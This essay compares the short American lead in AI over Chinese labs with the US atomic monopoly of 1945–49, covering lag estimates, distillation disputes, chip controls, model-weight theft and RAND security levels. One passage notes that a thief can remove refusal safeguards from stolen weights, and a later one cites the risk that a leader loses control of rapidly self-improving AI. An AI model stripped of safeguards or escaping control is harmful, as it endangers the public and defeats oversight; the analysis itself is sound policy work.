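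The assessment gave no lag in months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated one from its results in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). He put K3 about six months behind on cyber tasks and thought China was six to eight months behind overall. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months, with a minimum of four, and expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. These estimates fit the measurements of GLM-5.2 from the month before, and they are more believable than Stoica's estimate of two or three months, which was based on the first few days of public scores.

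### The gap at the end of 2026

In late October the testing company Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning, software and research tasks and more unpublished tests to its Intelligence Index. The entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"; 2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from fourth to twelfth as a result. It scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62. The rank exaggerates the fall, because three American companies account for nearly all of the top ten. The 18-point gap is more informative, though EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives it as only 11 to 12.

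Qi thinks the new tests exposed differences that the old ones had hidden. This is plausible, because models' scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. But it means the fall in rank can't show whether the American lead grew in the autumn or had been larger than it looked all along.

On 27 November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, only a month more than CAISI measured for DeepSeek in the spring. EconoTimes, by contrast, reported that K3.1 Pro had matched one closed American model within 93 days. Both could be right, since a company can match one model quickly and still be much further behind the best one.

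### What nine months amounts to

A lag in months means more when the technology is advancing faster. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that their time horizon on largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The conversion is:

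factor = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(9 ÷ 3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. At the rate models have been improving, a model nine months behind would manage just under five hours.

This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the doubling time holds for the whole nine months and that the follower is equally far behind on METR's tasks. Other doubling times give quite different results. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026.

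| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 9 months | 2.2 times | 3.8 times | 5.7 times |

A six-month lag at the fastest of these rates is a larger gap in ability than a nine-month lag at the slowest. Thezvi made the same point about K3, writing that it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

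### What shortens a lead

Knowing that a result is possible helps rivals, as it helped the Soviet government after Hiroshima. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It kept its training method secret, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored higher on Epoch's index than o1-mini, one of OpenAI's September models, but lower than the full o1, released in December. Chinese researchers may already have been working on the idea, so the example shows how fast a rival can follow but not how much OpenAI's announcement helped.

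When a laboratory publishes a method, its rivals don't have to rediscover it. Before releasing K3, Moonshot published two changes to its model design, one of which reduces the memory and computation needed for long texts. The company said these and other improvements had made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. American companies can read the same papers, so publication by Chinese laboratories can also help the leaders.

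Releasing a model's weights gives rivals a finished model. Since late July, anyone with enough chips has been able to run and adapt Moonshot's K3. This mostly helps companies that are behind Moonshot. Open weights do little to help Moonshot catch up with American companies, because their best models are closed.

Staff movement is harder to measure. An engineer who changes employers brings unpublished methods and practical skill of the kind that Nikolaus Riehl's team brought to Elektrostal. None of the testers tried to separate the effect of staff movement from that of everything else a rival learns.

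### The quarrel over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). The White House had already issued a memorandum on the subject in April, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had made similar accusations. In July the White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 on data taken illicitly from American laboratories, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the practice "IP theft".

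In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, had made the same argument in May. American companies do distil their own large models into smaller ones. The technique is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether Chinese companies broke those terms, and on what scale.

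The public evidence about K3 is suggestive but weak. McGuire points out that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and that its writing resembles Fable's. A model could pick up the name from the many Claude conversations posted online, but this explains the similar style less well. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the charge and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

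An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the evidence better. Even McGuire, who accepts the charge of theft, says distillation replaces only part of the training process, and a company that distils still needs compute for the rest. Moonshot's claimed efficiency gain, if accurate, also came largely from its own engineering. And distillation cannot begin until the stronger model is available, so it is better at keeping a follower within a few months of the leader than at putting it ahead.

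OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint effort against distillation, and both houses of Congress were working on bills by May. If distillation was the main cause of the Chinese advance, the lag should grow as these measures take effect. Ahmed lists the crackdown and chip controls among the reasons the lag may reach nine months. Because both work at the same time, a longer lag would not show which one caused it.

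### What lengthens a lead

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a large and growing Chinese deficit in compute, which Chinese developers try to reduce by smuggling chips and renting access to hardware abroad. The White House claims that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips located in Thailand. If so, the controls failed to block every route to the chips, much as the Combined Development Trust failed to close off every source of uranium. The controls may still have slowed Moonshot and raised its costs.

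Chinese factories can't yet replace the missing chips. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told Egypt Independent that they can't make enough, because American restrictions also stop Chinese chipmakers from expanding. Some of the shortage is Beijing's own choice, since President Trump had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's newest, but in mid-2026 Beijing had not yet officially allowed companies to import it. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists limited capital alongside the export controls as a constraint on Chinese start-ups.

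The shortage affects running a model as well as training it. McGuire notes that K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and has to run on specialised chips, nearly all of them American. Moonshot could publish K3's weights and still depend on American hardware to serve its customers.

Withholding a model also lengthens a lead, because rivals can neither distil the model nor study what it does. It makes the lead harder to see, too. The US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models from the market in June 2026, according to The Straits Times. After such a withdrawal, the public can no longer use the model, but its developer keeps what it has learned.

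AI that speeds up research could eventually matter more than any of this. Qi thinks it is becoming an important reason for the renewed American lead, because a company with better models can use them to write code and run experiments, and so build the next models sooner. A follower can do the same with open-weight models, or with closed ones if their developers sell it access. The leader gains the most from models it uses internally but has not yet released, which no outside benchmark measures.

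## What a rival would gain by stealing model weights

Klaus Fuchs sent Moscow a description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union then spent four years building the industry that could make one. Someone who steals a model's weights can skip most of that work because the weights are the finished product. The thief can copy them freely, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there. But the thief needs chips to run the model, and the weights do not include the methods used to train it.

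### A finished model without its recipe

To train a frontier model, a company needs compute, data and many technical improvements. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. A rival who stole the weights could skip the training, much as Kurchatov could have skipped making plutonium if a courier had brought him the finished metal instead of sketches. The rival would then need only enough compute to run the model and its architecture, the structure of the network that the weights fit into, which might be worked out from the weights themselves.

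A thief can also change the model by training it further. Many of the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are part of the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The company has no control over a stolen copy, so it can't cut off someone who misuses it, as it could with a customer who uses the model over the internet.

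Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training and running models, are closer than weights to what Fuchs supplied. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), argues that stolen weights let a rival use one frontier model, while stolen methods help it build its own. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had stolen this technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained much more useful.

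Stolen methods are of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply them, but they are easier to steal than weights. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, while some of the most valuable ideas are short enough for one person to remember or reveal in a casual conversation.

| | Weights only | Algorithmic secrets only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain | A working model | No model | A working model |
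| Chips needed | Enough to run it | Enough to train a new one | Enough to run it and train its successors |
| Ability to modify the stolen model | Yes, with the thief's own methods | No stolen model to modify | Yes, with the owner's methods |
| Value as the frontier advances | Falls steadily | Lasts until better methods replace them | Lasts longest |

The categories overlap a little, because the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

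### How long the gain lasts

*AI Security Priorities* includes the claim that a rival who stole model weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". A simple model helps to test this. Suppose that a rival is L months behind the frontier and steals a model that is a months behind it. If both sides then keep their old pace, the rival's own models stay L months behind, while the stolen one falls a month further behind every month. The rival uses whichever is better, so t months after the theft:

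lag = the smaller of L and a + t

Suppose L is 8 months, about what CAISI measured for DeepSeek in the spring of 2026, and a is 1 month. The lag drops to one month on the day of the theft. Four months later it has grown to five months, and seven months after the theft it is back to eight, when the rival's own latest model has caught up with the stolen one.

The table adds three variations, all with invented numbers.

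| Lag in months | At the theft | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One theft | 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| A theft every six months | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| One theft that speeds up the rival's own research by a quarter | 1 | 5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| One theft, after which the rival improves the stolen model at half the leader's pace | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

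A rival that steals a new model every six months is never more than seven months behind. Its average lag is four months, half what it would be without theft. This assumes every theft succeeds, but a company that discovered one would presumably try harder to prevent the next.

If the stolen model speeds up the rival's own research by a quarter, the rival's own models close the gap with the frontier by a quarter of a month every month. They overtake the stolen model after 5.6 months, when both are 6.6 months behind the frontier. If the stolen model then stops helping and the extra speed ends, the theft has permanently shortened the rival's lag by 1.4 months. If the extra speed lasted, the rival would reach the frontier after 32 months. But the leader can use models better than the stolen one to speed up its own research, so the rival is unlikely to keep such an advantage for long.

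The last row shows the value of being able to modify the model. A rival that can improve it at half the leader's pace takes 14 months, rather than seven, to fall eight months behind again. A rival that could match the leader's pace would stay one month behind indefinitely, so a single theft would remove most of the lead. To keep pace, though, it would need methods, data and chips about as good as the leader's.

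Stolen methods on their own follow a different course. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023 that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival eight months behind in methods would therefore need twice the compute for the same result, and stealing the methods would in effect double its stock of chips. To convert this into time, they put the yearly gain from better methods at about threefold and the growth in training compute at about fivefold. Together these make a fifteenfold gain, so a doubling takes

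12 months × log 2 ÷ log 15 ≈ 3 months

On these figures, stolen methods would cut an eight-month lag to about five months. That is a smaller gain than stolen weights give on the first day, but it should last longer because the methods carry over to every later model. However, the rival would first have to train a new model, and the estimate is an average, so some secrets would help much more than others.

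The claim that stealing weights could erase a lead of several years therefore looks too strong for the leading Chinese companies. Most testers place them four to nine months behind, and in the illustration a single theft helps for seven months. The claim is more plausible for a government that has no strong AI developer. If such a government were three years behind, the stolen model would be better than its own for almost all of that time, but a country so far behind would probably also be short of the chips to run it.

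A few months can still matter. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR reported, a thief who cuts their lag from eight months to one can handle tasks nearly four times as long. The thief might also take an unreleased model, and would then have a better one than any the public can use.

### What it costs to run a stolen model

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2025) argues that stolen weights are losing value. Reports at the time suggested that companies were gaining little from ever larger training runs and were improving their models by letting them work longer on each question. If training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the compute used for each answer grows a hundredfold, he argues, a thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. That cost had been falling by a factor of about four a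 year, a rate at which GPT-4's reported $78 million would shrink to about $5 million in two years. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, which would cost far more than the training at the scale on which people use leading models.

Ord gives a rough formula for the compute that a model uses over its lifetime:

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers), D the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data, d the number of questions people ask the model, and I the number of tokens it produces for each answer. Post-training is the further training after the main run. Stealing the weights saves a rival the cost of the main run and post-training, but not the cost of running the model. For a model like GPT-4, Ord takes N as 10¹², D as 10¹³ and I as 1,000, so running costs overtake the main training cost after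 ten billion questions. The table leaves out post-training and extends his example to two other cases.

| Use of the model | Questions | Tokens per answer | Training compute | Running compute | Share saved by theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass use, short answers | 10¹⁰ | 1,000 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 50% |
| Mass use, long reasoning | 10¹⁰ | 100,000 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 1% |
| Small government programme, long reasoning | 10⁷ | 100,000 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 91% |

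Ord's argument is therefore strong if the thief wants to compete with OpenAI for customers, but much weaker if the thief is an intelligence agency that wants the model for a limited number of difficult tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software.

Ord's assumption about training has also not held up well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe training compute as growing about fivefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says closed models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A thief would therefore save more now than when GPT-4 was developed. Ord's point about running costs still holds, so chip controls limit what a rival gains from theft as well as slowing its training. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model.

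### If the model does the research

The second half of Ord's essay supports the opposite conclusion, though he does not apply it to theft. Companies can use inference to train better models as well as to answer customers. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its network, which started with no knowledge of the game, suggested moves without looking ahead. A search program then used those suggestions to look many moves ahead, which produced much stronger play but needed far more compute. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search, so that it could find similar moves without searching, and then repeated the process with the improved network.

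After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the older version and a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without searching ahead through possible moves, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

Ord thinks that language models might improve in a similar way, but he cautions that the process could stall early, take too long, or work only in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If it did work, a thief with the right methods and enough chips could use a stolen model as the starting point for the next one.

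If AI sped up AI research, stolen weights would go out of date sooner but could also be more useful. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose AI makes its research ten times as fast. At that pace, a stolen copy only a month old would be as far behind as a ten-month-old model is today, so a thief who merely ran it would soon gain little from it. But if the thief could use the copy to speed up its own research by the same amount, it might stay close to the leader, while a rival without the stolen model fell far behind. The result would depend heavily on how many chips the thief had, because automated researchers need compute both to operate and to run experiments.

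### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attackers it should stop. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including US national security officials and security staff from frontier AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
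| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The same country can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. A leading state can run the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than a hundred times a year, but it reserves its best people and tools for the few operations that SL5 has to withstand. RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

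The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed sharply about the highest. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others thought impractical or unnecessary.

### What companies and governments do

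In 2025 none of the leading companies had publicly promised to withstand a determined attack by a major state. Anthropic claimed to have protected its stronger models against most attackers, but not against state programmes that specifically targeted it. According to Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths, and OpenAI made no concrete security commitments even for models with comparable dangers. Nevo worked on both RAND reports, so he was judging the companies by a scale he had helped create.

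Google DeepMind recommended SL4 for models that could automate AI research. But in the passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it added that the whole industry would have to adopt this level. Nevo's reason for such conditions is that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't, and much of the damage from a theft would fall on other people.

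Companies' actual security is harder to judge than their promises. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She also said that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's benchmark for SL2 rules out. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a harsher commentary, treats a series of security blunders at Anthropic over three months as evidence of low basic standards. Neither the talk nor the commentary is an audit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is similar but more cautious. It reports that some developers promise to defend against criminal groups and insiders, others make no public promises, and data centres may be unable to stop the most capable attackers.

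Work on the highest security level had begun by 2026. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) grew out of several months of work with frontier laboratories, government partners and security experts. It acknowledges that some of its requirements depart significantly from current practice. Nevo wanted the US government to go further and build highly secure data centres with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, however, finds no indication that the government will force companies to act.

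Companies also have to protect their methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many frontier developers may already meet the two lowest of their five security levels for algorithmic secrets. The highest level includes isolated buildings, travel restrictions, no remote work on the protected methods, and possibly living quarters on site. Khariton's scientists lived much like this at Sarov. The experts they consulted generally agreed that such measures would be costly, but did not agree on whether the benefits would justify them.

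Strict security can shrink the lead it is meant to protect. If it slowed the leader's research by a tenth, the leader would lose a month of its lead every ten months, and an eight-month lead would disappear in 80 months. This example, again only an illustration, shows why companies hesitate to adopt strict security. One theft of weights may help a rival for a few months, while a permanent slowdown keeps reducing the lead. The case for strict security is stronger if the stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon, because even a brief loss of control could then be disastrous.

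Wasil and colleagues think developers should have strong protection in place before they train such models, since a government can do much less once someone else has the weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a situation in which countries hold back from dangerous AI development because their rivals could sabotage it. In that situation, near-perfect security might make relations between states less stable. Security would have to be good enough to keep models away from terrorists, but weak enough for governments to see and disrupt each other's projects.

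### Known thefts and accusations

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of weights from models that were among the most capable of their time. Its sources describe a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a leak that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. These were leaks rather than proven thefts, which is probably why the two reports do not contradict each other.

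The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology, according to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in Shanghai. Prosecutors said he had told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

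In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On 20 August the judge overturned part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting him of espionage but upholding the theft conviction (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had meant to work with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

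The US government sanctioned five Chinese entities over the case on 19 October 2026: Ding's company, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. The government's accusation that they took part in the theft or supported it is not a court finding.

| Case | What left the company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Weights of a leading language model | Reported leak |
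| Mistral, 2024 | A model close to GPT-4 in performance | Leak confirmed by the company's head |
| Linwei Ding and Google, 2022–23 | Over 2,000 pages of trade secrets | Theft proved at trial, under appeal; espionage not proved |
| MiraclePlus and related entities | Same Google secrets | Alleged involvement |
| Six Chinese AI companies, 2026 | Answers from American models, for distillation | Alleged by three US agencies |

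eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the six companies are accused of distillation, so the accusation does not show that anyone has copied an American model outright.

No theft of weights has been confirmed, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. A careful thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, and both the victim and the thief may have reasons to keep quiet. Britain arrested Fuchs in 1950, more than eight years after he began passing on secrets, and the public learned about Oscar Seborer only in 2019, more than seventy years after he left Los Alamos.

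## Whether a short lead can be put to use

A lead is worth having only if the leader can do something with it before rivals catch up. The United States tried to use its atomic monopoly as a bargaining chip, as a deterrent and as the centre of its war plans. But it never managed to make the Soviet Union give up its own bomb or its hold on Eastern Europe, partly because the United States had very few bombs for most of those years.

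### What an atomic attack would have achieved

The US Department of Energy's official counts look small beside the disputes of the same years.

| Year | American bombs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Japan surrenders; Stalin orders the crash programme |
| 1946 | 9 | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy |
| 1947 | 13 | Talks on control continue without result |
| 1948 | 50 | The Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
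| 1949 | 170 | The blockade ends in May; RDS-1 explodes in August |

In October 1948, four months into the Berlin blockade, the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what atomic bombing would do to the Soviet Union in a war. Six officers, two each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, answered the following May in a top-secret report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). They examined the opening stage of the current war plan, Trojan, in which American bombers would attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. At one bomb per city, the attack required 70 bombs, so the United States probably could not have carried it out until some time in 1949.

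The officers assumed that every bomb would reach its target, and left a separate study to estimate how likely that was. Even so, they expected Soviet industry to lose only 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity, and only temporarily. As many as 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be hurt. The officers did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender or to critically weaken its control. They thought most Soviet people would see it as proof that the propaganda about foreign enemies was true, and would fight harder.

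The officers also concluded that the bombing would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. The army would run short of fuel later, because the bombing would badly damage the refineries, but American planners thought the army might overrun most of Western Europe in about 90 days.

Harmon and colleagues still thought the bomb was useful. They called it the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and wanted the United States to be ready to use it early. Their doubts that bombing would win the war are more believable because an Air Force general chaired the committee, and the Air Force had the most to lose from such doubts.

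### The Baruch Plan and the Berlin blockade

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from the uranium mines onwards. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet delegation wanted governments to ban and destroy atomic bombs first, and then discuss inspection.

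Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors and stopped its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its lead in return for a promise that nobody could check. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946, and it could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the plan was never adopted.

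Some of the plan's designers had expected this. Oppenheimer, who had drafted perhaps half of the report that Baruch built on, later testified that nobody at the time could be very confident that the Soviets would accept. He said that after he had spent a summer working with Baruch, agreement seemed unlikely "even for a dedicated optimist". The Federation of American Scientists points out that control required free access to laboratories and factories, which was incompatible with the Soviet system.

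A lead also gives little bargaining power when the other side expects it to end soon. Stalin had started his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and his officials were still promising a test in 1947. He had reason to wait rather than accept permanent foreign inspection, because he expected to end the American advantage himself within a year or two.

The monopoly also did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin for eleven months. American bombers could have attacked Soviet cities in response, but that would have started a war over access to West Berlin, and Harmon's committee thought bombing alone could not win a war with the Soviet Union.

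It is harder to tell what the monopoly prevented, because a successful deterrent leaves nothing to observe. The Korean War provides some indirect evidence. According to Burr, having his own bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950. If so, the lack of one had presumably held him back before. The Federation of American Scientists gives more weight to another motive, saying that Stalin agreed only after 48 telegrams from Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, and only because he had reason to believe that the Americans would stay out. The monopoly probably made Stalin more cautious without making him concede anything.

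### Arguments for striking first

Some people in the West thought the United States should use the monopoly while it lasted. By 1948 even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, suggested that the threat of immediate war might force the Soviet Union to accept nuclear disarmament. But the physicist Leo Szilard thought the greatest danger of an atomic arms race was a preventive war, one that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later.

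Talk of war grew more urgent as the lead ended. In late 1949 David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, noted in his diary that some officers thought war inevitable, while the most senior considered it likely within four or five years. A few days later he spoke to Senator McMahon, whose committee oversaw atomic energy in Congress. Lilienthal, who disliked what he was hearing, summed up the senator's view of the Russians in his own words as "blow them off the face of the earth, quick".

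No president adopted the idea. Robert Serber, a physicist from Los Alamos, told the Federation of American Scientists that people who had feared an American attack "did not understand America". An explanation based on national character is hard to test, and the military explanation is stronger. A first strike would have killed millions of people, left Stalin's government in power and given his army a reason to march west. US officials also expected the monopoly to last until about 1953, so few of them can have felt that time was running out before the Soviet test.

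### Superiority after the monopoly

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the monopoly but left the United States far ahead. By 1951 the United States had more than 400 weapons. The Soviet Union had at most five bombs by March 1950, and by Khariton's account it had none until 1951. Burr writes that it had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

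In October 1949 Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already attack the north-western United States and return home, and could reach targets further east on one-way flights. American officials had expected the Soviet bomb to come later than it did, and they now believed in a Soviet striking force that did not exist.

Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid provoking an American build-up. On 14 April 1950 officials from several departments sent Truman a report, NSC 68, which called for a massive increase in military spending. It also rejected preventive war, partly on the grounds that atomic attacks alone would not make Moscow give in. Truman approved its conclusions in September, after the Korean War had begun.

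The other American response was the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, under Oppenheimer, opposed developing it on 30 October 1949. The majority wrote that its dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further and proposed that nations pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and its atomic bombs would be enough of a deterrent in the meantime.

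Fermi and Rabi were in effect proposing that the United States use some of its lead to show restraint. Truman instead decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs confessed. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the confession did not determine the advice Truman received but may have made his decision politically unavoidable.

The Soviet Union might not have matched American restraint on the hydrogen bomb. Its government had ordered a study of the weapon in June 1948, and Kurchatov stepped up the work a few months after his first atomic test, before Truman's announcement. Andrei Sakharov then found a workable Soviet design of his own. That is hard to reconcile with the weapons scientist Herbert York's belief that the method might have gone undiscovered for 50 years without Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned hardest for the weapon.

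But waiting would have been less dangerous than it sounded. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952, 33 months after Truman's decision, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1953. If the Americans had waited for the Soviet test to begin their own program and taken the same 33 months, they would have tested in May 1956. They would have trailed in hydrogen bombs for nearly three years, but they would have had more than 1,000 atomic bombs.

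### How a few months could become decisive in AI

The measured American lead in AI is only months, so anyone who expects it to decide much has to explain why rivals would not catch up. The usual explanation is that AI may soon do most AI research. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

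Anthropic argued in May that a lead in AI might grow over time. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods, and this advantage compounds as models take over the research. Better AI would also speed up work on chips, biotechnology and materials. A government could deploy a new military capability within weeks, whereas a new bomber takes years to build. Anthropic thinks tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which it says would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028.

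An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that AI research becomes ten times as fast once models reach a certain level, and that the follower reaches this level eight months after the leader. In those eight months the leader makes as much progress as it would once have made in

8 months × 10 = 80 months

or more than six and a half years. The follower then speeds up too, so the gap stops growing, but the leader has had eight months in which to use it. With a threefold speed-up, the gap would be worth two years of progress at the old pace.

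The result depends heavily on the speed-up, which nobody knows. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, reports good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but says it is less clear how much automation would speed up improvements in the models' abilities. A laboratory with ten times as many automated researchers would not have ten times as many chips for their experiments, which could limit the speed-up. The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Theft or imitation that cut the delay from eight months to one would cut the gap from 80 months to ten.

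### Why domination might need a larger lead

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) bases its case on that kind of catching up. It discusses what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The paper argues that there may be no single decisive step, although people who favour a race tend to imagine one level of AI that dominates everything below it. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29.

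They give several reasons why a leader may never get that far ahead. Rivals can steal or distil its model. A country that fears domination can sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Better software does not quickly produce the large numbers of drones and other weapons that military strength depends on, because robotics is advancing more slowly. And the faster the leader's AI improves, the more likely the leader is to lose control of it, in which case no country has the advantage.

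The argument about theft is weaker than they suggest. They write that competitors skilled enough to use and improve stolen weights may always be able to catch up by stealing them. But apart from leaks, no theft of a frontier company's weights has been publicly confirmed, and a thief would still need chips. Their argument about control is harder to answer, because it applies even to a leader with perfect security.

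Barnett and Scher list seven things that an American government project to dominate AI would have to do: keep its lead, keep its models from terrorists, avoid war, overcome limits in hardware or software, keep control of its AI, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and avoid a seizure of power at home. A plan with this many requirements can fail even when each looks achievable. If each had an 80 per cent chance of success and they were independent, the project would meet all seven only about 21 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent is invented and the seven are surely not independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

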